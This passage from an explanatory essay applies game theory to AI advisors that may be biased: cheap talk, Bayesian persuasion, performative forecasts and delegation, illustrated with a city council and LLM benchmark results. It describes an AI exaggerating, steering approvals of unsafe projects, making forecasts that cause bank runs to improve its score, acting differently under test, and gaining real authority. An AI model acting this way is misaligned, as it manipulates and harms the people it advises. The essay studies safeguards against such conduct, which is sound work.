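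The researchers then told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, but not where the boundaries lie. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. Two other reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3, did so in 20% to 64%, and the four models without built-in reasoning almost never did. In another test, the researchers gave the models an interval count that could not fit. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, but the other models hardly ever did, so Gemini probably worked out at least some of the answers. GPT-5.5 may have been applying a formula to whatever number it received, and the formula is common enough that any of the models could have learned it in training.

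The original scoring program missed all of this. When GPT-5.5 wrote "Interval 7", the program read the 7 as a quantity, so it scored an almost perfect seven-interval strategy as if it had two. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found the mistake by checking the wording of the messages.

The models usually did worse when they used the equilibrium strategy. Their listener was a statistical program that had learned from earlier examples how each model's messages related to the truth. This program automatically subtracts a constant exaggeration, so with a bias of 12 million a model loses only 144 points by reporting the truth plus 12 million, compared with 496 if it names intervals. Naming intervals is a best response only to a listener who already expects them. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the stronger models can be strategically vague but do not tend to be, and they acknowledge that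 they did not test a situation where vagueness would improve a model's results.

### Why the result is only partly reassuring

The statistical listener learned from messages paired with the correct answers, which a city council usually doesn't have. To build a similar record, the council would have to find out many times what the right amount had been. Without one, it may not know how much to subtract to correct for the advisor's bias.

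Suppose the right amount is 60 million and the AI's bias is 40, but the council subtracts only 12 from the AI's figure. The AI reports 100, so the council spends 88 and loses 784 points, almost as much as it loses on average with no advice. An AI would also report the truth plus its bias to manipulate a council that believed every word, so the benchmark cannot distinguish an AI that exaggerates openly from one that expects a trusting listener.

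The models' lack of inclination may also be temporary. Their developers did not train them to win this game, but a company that rewarded a shopping assistant for how much its customers bought would be training it to do something similar. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a survey of game theory and reinforcement learning, training will eliminate any way of communicating that is not an equilibrium, whatever the design of the network.

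In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied an advisor that is a simple learning program. It keeps a table of how well each message has worked for each possible truth, and increasingly sends the messages that worked best. They prove that when the program's ideal action is higher than the listener's, the program never settles into any stable strategy, including Crawford and Sobel's intervals. In their simulations, it typically sends one message for everything above some threshold. Below the threshold it reveals almost everything, but keeps raising its figures, so the meaning of each one keeps changing. Both sides still do better than in the best Crawford–Sobel equilibrium.

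Training can therefore destroy every fixed code without destroying the information. But Calvano and colleagues assume the listener always knows the program's current strategy. A council that is always one step behind, subtracting 12 when the AI has begun to add 24, overspends by 12 million and loses 144 points each time. With a bias this small, that is still better than the 352 points it would lose in equilibrium. With a bias of 40 million, a council one step behind loses 1,600 points, nearly twice what it would lose by ignoring the AI. Calvano and colleagues also accept that their program is far simpler than a modern AI system, so their result is better evidence about the pressure that rewards create than about what a language model would say.

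Even when the program shared the listener's goals, its messages were not perfectly informative. It sometimes sent random messages to learn, and a listener who knew this reacted cautiously to every message. The program then exaggerated to compensate, like the well-meaning AI that faces a sceptical council. In the main setting, the listener still got at least 98% of the possible benefit in every stable outcome.

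### An advisor that commits to a rule

If the AI in the flood game could bind itself to a reporting rule in advance, it would choose complete honesty. Under any rule the council understands, the AI's expected loss is the council's plus the square of the bias, so whatever informs the council also helps the AI. Commitment helps the principal much less when the advisor wants the same decision whatever the truth is.

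*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses an advisor that chooses a reporting rule before it learns the facts, tells the principal the rule, and cannot depart from it. The paper's main example is a prosecutor who wants convictions. The same numbers can describe a council that has to approve or reject projects, such as new reservoirs above the city, on the advice of an AI that wants every project approved. Each project has a 30% chance of being safe, and the council approves one if it thinks the chance is at least 50%.

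Out of 100 projects, 30 are safe and 70 are not. The AI's best rule is to recommend all 30 safe projects and 30 of the unsafe ones, chosen at random. The council knows this rule, so when the AI says "approve", the council concludes that the project has a 50% chance of being safe and approves it. When the AI says "reject", the council knows the project is unsafe.

| Advice | Projects approved out of 100 | Correct decisions out of 100 |
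|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70 |
| Cheap talk | 0 | 70 |
| Complete honesty | 30 | 100 |
| The AI's best rule | 60 | 70 |

Cheap talk achieves nothing here because the AI would always say "approve". If the AI commits to a rule instead, it gets 60 approvals, even though the council knows that 70 of the projects are unsafe and fully understands what the AI is trying to do. The council gains nothing, because it is right about the 40 projects it rejects and half of the 60 it approves, for a total of 70, the same as if it had rejected everything.

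The council's average confidence that a project is safe must stay at 30%, so advice can raise its confidence in some projects only by lowering it in others. The AI therefore does best by raising it no further than approval requires. If "approve" meant a 60% chance of safety, the AI could recommend more unsafe projects and the council would still approve them, so under the AI's best rule, "approve" leaves the council exactly undecided. For the same reason, the AI never recommends rejecting a safe project. Sixty approvals at 50% and 40 rejections at 0% give the required average of 30%.

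The council would get much better advice if it could bind itself to approve only projects with at least a 90% chance of being safe. The AI could then mix only 3.3 unsafe projects on average with the 30 safe ones, so the council would be right about 97 times in 100. But the council would have to keep its promise even when the AI offered a project with a 70% chance of being safe, which the council would be tempted to approve.

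Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that an advisor gains at least as much by committing as it could through any other form of communication with the same rational principal, so 60 approvals is the most any AI could get from this council. They list several situations where commitment is realistic. For example, researchers must register a medical trial before enrolling anyone, and a school can adopt a coarse grading scale.

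Hasani Balyani and colleagues think cheap talk better describes language models, which have the facts before they write and cannot commit to a rule that outsiders can verify. One counterargument is that engineers can run a fixed copy of a model thousands of times and estimate its rule far more precisely than they could a human expert's. But the model may respond differently when it detects a test, and the estimate holds only until the developer updates the model.

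### Many questions at once

In the reservoir example the council gains nothing from the AI's best rule. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, asked how much a person could gain when an AI gives advice on many questions at once. In their model a person answers *n* yes-or-no questions and scores a point for each correct answer. The AI knows all the answers, commits to a rule, and scores a point whenever the person says "yes", whatever the truth. Let *R*₀ be the person's expected score without advice, and *R* the highest expected score the person can get when the AI uses a rule that is best for itself. Yachbes and Tardos prove that

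*R* ≤ (*n* + *R*₀)/2.

So the advice closes at most half the gap between the person's unaided score and a perfect one. Someone who always picks the more likely answer already gets at least half the questions right on average, so *R* is at most 3/2 times *R*₀.

The proof combines two observations. To begin with, the AI's success limits the person's. On any question, count one point if the person is right and one if the person says "yes". The total is at most 2 if the true answer is "yes" and exactly 1 if it is "no". Adding up the questions gives

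*R* + *S* ≤ *n* + *P*,

where *S* is the expected number of times the person says "yes" and *P* is the expected number of questions whose true answer is "yes".

The AI can also always get a good number of "yes" answers by using a decoy. It draws a second, fictitious set of answers from the same probabilities as the real one and shows the person both, without saying which is real. Each set is equally likely to be the real one, so the person is willing to say "yes" to any question where at least one set has "yes". For a single question with a 30% chance of "yes", this gets a "yes" 51% of the time.

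Let *M* be the number of "yes" answers the AI could get if it could persuade the person about each question separately. A question with a 30% chance of "yes" adds 0.6 to *M*, as in the reservoir example, and one with a chance of 50% or more adds 1. The decoy always yields at least (*M* + *P*)/2, so the AI's best rule must too. Substituting this into the inequality gives *R* ≤ *n* + (*P* − *M*)/2, which equals (*n* + *R*₀)/2 because *R*₀ = *n* + *P* − *M*.

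The 3/2 bound limits how much the AI can help, despite the word "guarantees" in the title. The person is guaranteed only *R*₀, the score they would have had without the AI.

If the questions are independent, meaning that knowing the answer to one doesn't help predict the others, the person gains nothing from the advice. The AI can treat each question separately and keep the whole benefit for itself. If the questions are nearly independent, the gain is small. For example, if every possible combination of answers is at least 95% as likely as it would be under independence, advice on 100 questions can add at most five correct answers on average.

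Connections between the questions can help the person, because a message that creates doubt useful to the AI on one question may settle another. Yachbes and Tardos construct an example with six questions in which the person expects 3.1 correct answers without advice and 3.9 with it, a ratio of 39/31, or about 1.26. The AI would get 5.8 "yes" answers if it could handle each question separately, but it gets only 5 because the questions are connected. The AI's loss of 0.8 equals the person's gain. Nobody knows yet whether the largest possible ratio is nearer 1.26 or 1.5, and the researchers leave open what happens when several persuaders compete.

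### What the council has to know

A council can be sure that advice won't leave it worse off only if it knows the AI's rule. Suppose it believes that the AI follows the rule for 60 approvals, but the AI actually recommends every project. The council approves all 100 and is right about only 30. It could catch this by counting the recommendations, without learning which projects were safe. If only 30 projects in 100 are safe, no rule can make more than 60 recommendations credible, so an AI that recommends more must be breaking the rule. But the council needs to know from another source that 30 in 100 are safe, and a city that relies on the AI for its engineering may have got that figure from the AI too. Counting also fails if the AI recommends the right number of projects but the wrong ones. If the AI favours one builder and only 10 of its 60 recommendations are safe, the council is again right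 about only 30 of the 100 projects.

The council also has to know the bias. In the flood game, suppose the AI reports the truth plus a bias that is equally likely to be 0 or 24 million. The best fixed correction is to subtract 12 million, but the council then always misses by 12 million and loses 144 points. In general, its average loss equals the variance of the bias, so once the standard deviation passes about 29 million, the council would do better to ignore the AI than to subtract the average bias. The language models in the benchmark had their bias written in the prompt, but a bias acquired in training comes with no such description. Because of the prediction gap, the AI may know how large a bias the council suspects, while the council can only guess at the real one.

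Finally, the council has to draw the right conclusions from what it hears. Kamenica's (2019) review of the field restricts the theory to people who understand how the information was produced and update their beliefs correctly, which real people often fail to do. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites experiments in which listeners trusted messages too much even though they knew the sender's incentives.

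Some uncertainty on the AI's part about how the council reasons would protect the council. Suppose the AI thinks the council is equally likely to need 50% or 60% confidence to approve a reservoir. If the AI mixes in 30 unsafe projects, it gets either 60 approvals or none, an average of 30. If it mixes in only 20, it is certain to get 50. So the AI does better by being more honest, and the council makes 80 correct decisions out of 100 instead of 70. If the AI could predict that the council needs only 50%, it would go back to 30 unsafe projects, and the council would make ten fewer correct decisions through no mistake of its own.

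The knowledge gap creates a problem even for a council that reasons perfectly. Tadepalli's post *bayesian persuasion*, which applies the theory to persuasive AI, comes with the objection that in most cases nobody can list all the possible states of the world, as the calculations above require. A council that has never heard of a particular way for a dam to fail assigns it no probability, and if only the AI knows about it, the AI decides whether the council ever considers it.

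## When a prediction changes what it predicts

The AI in the flood game was biased toward getting the council to overspend. One way to avoid this bias is to ask an AI only for forecasts and reward it only for accuracy, so that it has no stake in what anyone decides. This works if the forecast does not affect the outcome, as with a forecast of rain. But a forecast that a bank will fail can help cause the failure by prompting depositors to withdraw their money.

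### Scoring a forecast that changes nothing

A *scoring rule* is a formula that gives a forecaster points based on the probability it reported and what then happened. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster maximizes its expected score by reporting the probability it believes, and *strictly proper* if any other report lowers that expected score.

The quadratic rule is a common example. Suppose the AI reports a probability *p* that an event will happen. It scores 1 − 2(1 − *p*)² if the event happens and 1 − 2*p*² if it does not. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score works out as

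*q*² + (1 − *q*)² − 2(*p* − *q*)².

The first two terms measure how predictable the event is. They add up to 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a certainty. The last term is a penalty for misreporting. If the forecast has no effect on the event, *q* is fixed and the AI can change only the penalty, so it does best by reporting *p* = *q*. For example, an AI that believes the probability is 70% expects 0.58 points if it reports 70% and 0.50 if it reports 90%.

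The logarithmic rule is also strictly proper. It scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Developers use a version of this rule to train language models to predict text.

### A forecast that can start a bank run

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so their reaction rule now links the forecast to the event itself. If the newspaper prints a probability *p*, the true probability of a run becomes

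*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

A forecast *p* is *self-consistent* if it is accurate once people have reacted to it, so that *f*(*p*) = *p*. In this example, the self-consistent forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%.

| Forecast | Probability of a run once printed | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
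| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

The forecasts of 10% and 90% are both honest and earn the same score, although a run is nine times as likely after the 90% forecast. The quadratic rule rewards certainty equally whether the bank is almost certain to survive or almost certain to fail.

An AI that simply maximises its expected score will print 100% instead of either. This makes a run 94.6% likely, so the forecast is 5.4 percentage points too high, which lowers the AI's expected score by only 0.006. But the outcome is also more predictable than it would be at 90%, which raises the score by 0.078. The AI in this example has no wish to harm the bank and causes the run only because that makes its forecast score well.

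Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. Suppose a council evacuates a district whenever the forecast probability of drownings is above 50%. The true probability is 5% if people leave and 80% if they stay. Any forecast above 50% makes the true probability 5%, and any other forecast makes it 80%. If the true probability changes with the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast is self-consistent.

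### Why a slightly wrong forecast scores best

Suppose the newspaper's AI in the bank example prints 91% instead of 90%. The probability of a run rises to 90.6%, which makes the event more predictable and adds 0.010 to the expected score. The penalty for being wrong by 0.4 percentage points is only 0.00003. In general, when the AI moves away from a self-consistent forecast, the penalty grows with the square of the movement, while predictability changes in direct proportion to it. For a small enough movement in the right direction, the gain is therefore larger than the penalty, unless the forecast has no influence at that point or the event is exactly as likely as not.

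Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of this for every smooth, strictly proper scoring rule. Leaving aside forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%, if the readers' reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth reactions, the best-scoring report has zero probability of being self-consistent.

They also limit how wrong the best-scoring report can be. If a forecast of a yes-or-no event is scored by the quadratic rule, and each point of change in the forecast moves the true probability by at most *L* points, the error is at most *L* times the distance between the report and 50%. Suppose a city is voting on a flood levy, some voters like to back the likely winner, and the self-consistent forecast of a "yes" is 70%.

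| Change in true probability per 10 points of forecast | Best-scoring forecast | True probability of a "yes" | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 2.5 | 80% | 72.5% | 7.5 |
| 3 | 85% | 74.5% | 10.5 |
| 4 | 100% | 82% | 18 |
| 6 | 100% | 88% | 12 |
| 8 | 100% | 94% | 6 |

The error shrinks again at the bottom of the table because the forecast can't go above 100% and the voters increasingly follow it. At that point, the AI has raised the probability of a "yes" from 70% to 94%. A very influential forecaster can therefore have a good record by changing events, even if it is no better than others at foreseeing them.

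Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five possible outcomes with randomly generated reactions. In the 948 runs that finished, the distance between the best-scoring report and the true probabilities (the square root of the summed squared errors) had a mean of 0.10 and a median of 0.076. They conclude that errors above 5 to 10% are common. The simulated reactions were simple and linear, so these results are weak evidence of how large the errors would be with real readers.

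A different scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer likes if there are only two outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit. But the stakes then have to vary enormously with the probability. A human expert might need to have millions of dollars at stake near 67% and a few cents near 50%, and an AI trained this way might learn to forecast badly wherever the stakes are low. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

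### Why understanding people makes it worse

To exploit its influence, the AI has to know how people will react. Suppose that in the levy example, a 10-point rise in the forecast moves the result by 3 points, but the AI doesn't know in which direction. Voters might join the likely winner, or the levy's supporters might stay at home because they expect it to pass anyway. If the AI considers both equally likely, its expected influence is zero, and its best report is an honest 70%.

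Now suppose the AI learns which kind of voters it faces. If they join the winner, it reports 85%, but the true probability is 74.5%. If they relax, it reports 66%, but the true probability is 71%. In both cases the AI knows more than before, but the public gets a worse forecast. A wider prediction gap therefore makes a score-maximising AI less honest.

A better forecaster will also tend to have more influence, because people act on forecasts they trust. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes describe an extreme version of this worry. Life is chaotic, so the most predictable worlds may be those in which all humans are dead or under an AI's control. An AI would need extraordinary influence through its answers to bring that about, but it would need much less to cause a bank run, and markets already react to forecasts.

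### Whether training creates the incentive

Some training methods could accidentally reward an AI for causing bank runs. In ordinary gradient training, however, developers adjust the AI towards whatever report would have scored better given what happened. Each adjustment treats the outcome as fixed, so the AI gets no credit for having caused it. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, this leads to self-consistent forecasts. In the bank example, an AI that starts anywhere below 60% ends up at 10%, and one that starts above 60% ends up at 90%. Both forecasts are honest, but what happens to the bank depends on where training began.

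Reinforcement learning tries out different reports and makes the high-scoring ones more frequent. It also credits the AI for the outcomes its reports cause, so it pushes the newspaper's AI towards 100%. Choosing between trained models by their past scores can have the same effect. A newspaper that compared an AI printing 10% with one printing 100% would see the second score higher, 0.892 against 0.82. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) adds that competition between companies could select such forecasters, and that an AI might learn to search through possible reports for the one with the highest expected score.

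Training only on historical data removes the influence, since past events can't react to a new forecast. But Rubi and Johannes point out that this training doesn't determine how the AI will behave later. An AI that takes its own influence into account and one that ignores it would perform equally well on every historical example, and would differ only once people began to act on the forecasts. Rubi and Johannes think an AI that ignores its influence would be ideal for safety, but they do not know how to make training produce one.

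### Scoring only the forecasts nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, an AI that earns points only when nobody sees its answer. After the AI has answered, a random draw occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. The rest of the time, the AI gets no points, and people read the answer after the operators shut it down. The AI can't tell in advance whether its answer will be hidden, so it does best by predicting what would happen if it were. It gains nothing by manipulating readers, because it earns no points when people read its answer.

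The answer may then be wrong once people read it. If the bank would have a 20% risk of a run without a forecast, the AI predicts 20%, and publishing that forecast lowers the true risk to about 16%. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would have made 6 without a published prediction, the fully trained network predicts 6, and the company then makes 7.8. The self-consistent prediction, the one that would be correct when published, is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were hidden, but not when they were published.

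For disasters that people can prevent, the counterfactual answer is often the useful one. A city council wants to know how many people would drown if nobody acted on a warning. But to train the AI, the city must leave some real warnings unread. If it hides one answer in a hundred, it needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored examples. Some questions also require someone to act without seeing the answer. To test a forecast of whether a medical treatment will work, doctors have to try the treatment while the forecast stays hidden.

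The method also fails if people can get the same information elsewhere. A council whose answer is hidden will be tempted to ask again in different words. Rubi and Johannes describe two companies with counterfactual oracles that both predict semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that its own answer is hidden but that people can read the other's. If two newspapers used such oracles in the bank example, and readers reacted to either forecast as before, the oracles would adjust to each other until both forecast 10%, 60% or 90%. The forecasts would again be self-fulfilling, even though neither oracle gained anything from its own influence.

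### Auditing the forecaster

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) studies a forecaster that faces a penalty if an audit finds a misreport. Suppose the probability of failing the audit is the square of the gap between the report and the honest 70%. In the levy example with an influence of 3 points per 10, the best report without audits is 85%, which would carry a 2.25% risk of failing. With a penalty twice the difference between the best and worst possible scores, the best report falls to 72.5%. With a penalty five times that size, it falls to 70.6%.

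Chan proves that no penalty can bring the report to 70% if the forecaster is also paid by a strictly proper scoring rule. Near the honest report, the expected penalty shrinks with the square of the gap, as the loss from inaccuracy did before, while the gain from influence shrinks only in proportion to the gap. Chan therefore suggests paying a flat fee and relying on audits alone. The forecaster then does best by reporting honestly, because it gains nothing from making events predictable.

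An auditor has to know roughly what the honest forecast would have been. Investigators can demand a bank's internal documents to see what its analysts believed, but Chan admits it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. Penalties in training could serve as that cost, as they could against inflated figures, but an auditor who can't tell 70% from 85% provides no deterrent. The wider the verification gap, the more forecasts there are that an auditor can't check that precisely.

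### Asking about each option separately

A forecast affects the world through what people do in response, so a council could ask for a separate forecast for each option. Suppose it is choosing between two embankments, the first with a 50% probability of lasting fifty years and the second with 25%. The council builds whichever gets the better forecast, and a quadratic rule scores the AI's forecast for that one.

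If the AI is honest, the council builds the first embankment and the AI's expected score is 0.5 points. If it falsely claims that the first has only a 20% probability of lasting, the council builds the second, so the false forecast is never tested. The AI's honest forecast of 25% for the second then gives it an expected score of 0.625. The AI has steered the city towards the embankment more likely to fail, because its failure is easier to predict.

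Hudson credits a version of this example to Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that the problem has no general solution with one forecaster. If the council always picks the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that the council gets the best option. Random choice can restore honesty, but only if the council gives every option, including terrible ones, some chance of selection.

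Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) avoid the impossibility by having the expert choose the action and rewarding it in proportion to how good the outcome is. If the AI earns a point when the embankment lasts, it expects 0.5 points from the first design and 0.25 from the second, so it correctly picks the first. But the council must now put a value on every outcome, including effects on the river view and the demolition of homes. Hudson notes that the method can also fail if the outcome changes what the principal wants or its ability to report honestly. For example, an AI rewarded according to the council's satisfaction could gain by changing what the council wants.

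Hudson's own solution keeps the scoring rule neutral between outcomes but uses two forecasters, each receiving its own score minus the other's. Under the quadratic rule, the terms for predictability are the same for both forecasters and cancel out, leaving only the difference in their errors. Neither forecaster therefore gains by making the world more predictable.

Suppose both AIs understate the first embankment at 20%, and the council believes the more favourable forecast for each option. If either AI switches to the honest 50%, the council builds the first embankment and that AI finishes 0.18 points ahead. If both overstate the second embankment at 60%, either can switch to the honest 25% without changing the decision and finish about 0.25 points ahead. The only stable outcomes are those in which both AIs are honest about the best option and the council chooses it. Hudson proves that,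 among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike and all forecasters alike, only this zero-sum form guarantees that result, so developers are unlikely to arrive at it by accident.

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight possible actions and eight outcomes. Models trained without the zero-sum rule became very accurate about whichever action the simulated principal took. Their accuracy across all the actions rose early and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving. With the zero-sum rule, both accuracy and results kept rising. The rule also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned to manipulate.

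The proofs assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities. There is no proof for forecasters with different information, though the method still worked in one version of the experiment, where Hudson got two differing forecasts from a single model by randomly switching off parts of it. The forecasters must also care only about points, unlike rival advisors with goals of their own. And the council has to describe its options in detail, because if it asks only about "a wall", a forecast can still influence the height and the route. Hudson shows that the council can narrow down a long list by repeatedly comparing two halves of it. A thousand designs take about ten comparisons.

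### An AI with no stake in the outcome

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded a nonprofit called LawZero to build a "Scientist AI" that understands the world without preferring any particular future. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain that an agent needs intelligence, goals and ways of affecting the world. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

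The idea dates from 2025, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out its latest form. Before training, a program sorts the data into established facts, such as measurements and proofs, and claims that somebody made. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The AI learns that the company said this, and whether the product is safe remains a separate question. This is meant to stop the AI from simply repeating what people say or adopting their goals.

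Developers then train a "Predictor" to estimate how probable any statement is, given a fixed set of data. They must not reward a version of the Predictor, or choose it over another, because of what its forecasts caused. This rules out both reinforcement learning on real-world results and picking the model with the best record after release. If the newspaper's forecast starts a run, the run can enter the data for a later model as an ordinary event, but developers don't reward the current model for it.

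The Predictor can still predict how its forecasts would affect events. Separate code decides what to publish. It queries the Predictor for the probability of a bank run if the newspaper printed 10%, 20% and so on, and looks for a forecast that would remain accurate once printed. If there are several, it chooses by written criteria, and it withholds any answer that would raise the risk of serious harm too far above the risk of publishing nothing. For the bank, it could choose 10% over 90%. For an election, someone would have to write down which result is better. Rubi and Johannes raise the same difficulty for oracles in general, but in Bengio's design people can at least inspect the choice in the code.

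If no self-consistent forecast exists, the code can publish the one that comes closest. In the evacuation example, the closest forecast is 50%, which is just too low to trigger the evacuation and leaves an 80% probability of drownings. The check against harm would not block this forecast if the council would not evacuate without a forecast either. A forecast of 80% would save lives by triggering the evacuation, but it would turn out wrong, so the criteria would have to put safety above accuracy to allow it.

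Bengio and colleagues also prove that the probability of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most the share of dangerous Predictors among those with similar training error, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. If the share were one in a billion and training could raise it a thousandfold, the risk would be at most one in a million. Neither number comes from measurements. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because a major catastrophe would require the AI to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and that nothing in training favours such a pattern. They specify what the sorting program must achieve but don't provide a finished one.

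The argument about coordination does not apply to the bank run, which a single bad forecast can start. In that case, the design depends on an accurate Predictor and the check before publication. The proof also does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or cases where several Predictors react to one another, as the two newspapers' oracles did. The training rules bind only the developers. If customers keep moving to whichever forecaster has the best record, they will favour forecasters that make their own forecasts come true, even if no developer rewarded an AI for doing so.

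## Who should have the last word

If a council takes advice from an AI with a bias of 12 million and then decides for itself, its expected loss is 352 points. If it lets the AI spend the money, it loses only 144. The council therefore does better by giving up the decision, even though it knows the AI will overspend every time.

### Listening or handing over

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a principal should prefer handing control to a better-informed agent over communicating with it, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the flood game we can work out where the limit lies. If the most informative equilibrium has *N* intervals, the council's expected loss from listening is

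1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3,

and its loss from handing over is *b*². With two or more intervals, the second term alone is at least *b*², so handing over wins whenever the AI can say anything credible. With one interval the council learns nothing and loses 1/12, which is still more than *b*² until the bias reaches about 29 million.

| Bias (millions) | Expected loss if the council listens and decides | Loss if the AI decides |
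|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 1 |
| 4 | 132 | 16 |
| 12 | 352 | 144 |
| 24 | 784 | 576 |
| 30 | 833 | 900 |

A small bias does little harm in itself, but it makes the AI's messages vague, and the vagueness harms the council much more. At a bias of 1 million, the council loses 33 times as much by listening to the AI and then deciding for itself as by handing the decision to the AI.

The council can do better still by setting a spending limit. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016), in *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation*, note that in this kind of model an upper limit on the agent's discretion beats full delegation. With a bias of 12 million, the best limit is 88 million. The AI hits this limit whenever the right amount is between 76 and 100 million, a range whose average is 88 million. The expected loss falls from 144 to 121. With a bias of 30 million, a limit of 70 million reduces the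 expected loss from 900 to 540, so the council should let even this AI decide how much to spend, up to the limit.

Dessein found that keeping a veto usually hurts the principal unless the conflict is extreme, even though a veto seems safer than a limit. Suppose the council spends 50 million whenever it rejects a proposal. The AI knows that 55 million is right but would like to spend 67 million. If it proposes 67, the council works out that 55 is right and prefers its own 50. So the AI proposes 75, which the council would accept from an AI that thought 63 was right. Because of the veto, the AI again chooses its proposal to influence what the council believes, and the council overspends by 20 million instead of the 12 million it would overspend if the AI could simply spend 67.

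Listening to the AI can be better than handing it the decision if the AI knows less. *Informational control and organizational design* shows that a principal who can restrict the precision of the expert's information can reverse Dessein's result. Suppose the AI with a bias of 12 million can find out only which quarter of the range contains the right amount. Exaggerating by one quarter would raise spending by 25 million, which is 13 million more than the AI wants, while an honest report leaves spending 12 million lower than it wants. So the AI tells the truth, and the council's expected loss is only 52 points. But the council has to keep the exact figure from the AI, and a very capable AI might reconstruct it from maps and rainfall records.

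### When approval becomes a formality

Councils can also lose control of decisions they never hand over. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's directors but limited real authority.

In their model, a principal learns enough to choose for herself in a share *E* of cases. In the rest, a subordinate who has found the relevant facts, with probability *e*, recommends the project that suits him best. On average this project gives the principal a fraction *α* of what her own favourite would. She could reject it, but an uninformed principal risks picking something worse, so she approves. As a share of the most she could get, and before counting the effort of learning, her expected benefit is

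*E* + (1 − *E*)*eα*.

Suppose the council studies 5% of its decisions properly, the AI knows the answer 99% of the time, and *α* is 0.8. The council gets about 80% of the possible benefit, and the AI in effect makes 94% of the decisions. The council could take some of them back by studying more, but each extra percentage point of decisions it studies adds only 1 − *eα*, or about 0.2 points, to its benefit. If the AI knew the answer only half the time, the gain would be 0.6 points. As the AI's knowledge improves, the council has less reason to study decisions itself, and real authority passes to the AI without a vote.

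Aghion and Tirole add that overload and urgency shift real authority in the same direction. Company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to approve it, because they have no time left to investigate. An AI that produces recommendations faster than people can read them puts a council in the same position every week. Aghion and Tirole see a benefit in giving away formal authority too, because subordinates make more effort to learn when nobody can overrule them. This matters less for an AI that gathers the information anyway.

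### When the council does not know the bias

The case for handing over weakens when the AI's bias is uncertain, because losses grow with the square of the error. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the bias is 5 million and a 25% chance that it is 60 million. If the council lets the AI decide, the expected loss is 0.75 × 5² + 0.25 × 60², or about 919 points, compared with 833 if it ignores the AI. Ignoring the AI is therefore better, even though the average bias is just under 19 million, well below the limit of 29 million.

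| Arrangement | Council's expected loss |
|---|---|
| The AI decides, with no limit | 919 |
| The council ignores the AI and spends 50 million | 833 |
| The AI says "low" or "high" and the council decides | 460 |
| The AI decides, up to a limit of 70 million | 373 |

When the AI can say only "low" or "high", the slightly biased version says "low" if the right amount is below 34 million, and the badly biased version always says "high". In equilibrium, the council spends 17 million when it hears "low" and 61 million when it hears "high". Keeping the last word halves the council's loss compared with letting the AI decide, because a badly biased AI can then get it to spend at most 61 million.

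The limit does better still, but to set it the council has to know roughly how bad the AI might be. The council also has to be able to describe the danger as a limit, which is easy for a budget but much harder for a medical treatment or a piece of software, where a harmful choice may look the same as a safe one.

*Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) tested in the laboratory how people handle this choice. A manager had to pick one of three projects, and only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three of them, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the worker's favourite gave the manager 10 points, while another project would have given her 120. The manager could listen to the worker and then decide, or let the worker decide, with or without ruling out some projects. In theory, a manager who delegates should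 allow all three projects if the chance that both want the same one is above 70%. If the chance is between 52% and 70%, she should rule out the project the worker prefers in the fourth situation, and if it is below 52%, she should leave the worker no choice.

Managers who delegated set tighter limits when their interests diverged more from the workers'. But how well their interests matched had no consistent, significant relationship with whether managers delegated at all, and they often kept the decision. Keeping it worked better than the simplest equilibria predict, because workers almost always told the truth when interests agreed and distorted it mainly when interests conflicted. Managers still got bad information when they most needed the truth.

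### When the AI should wait

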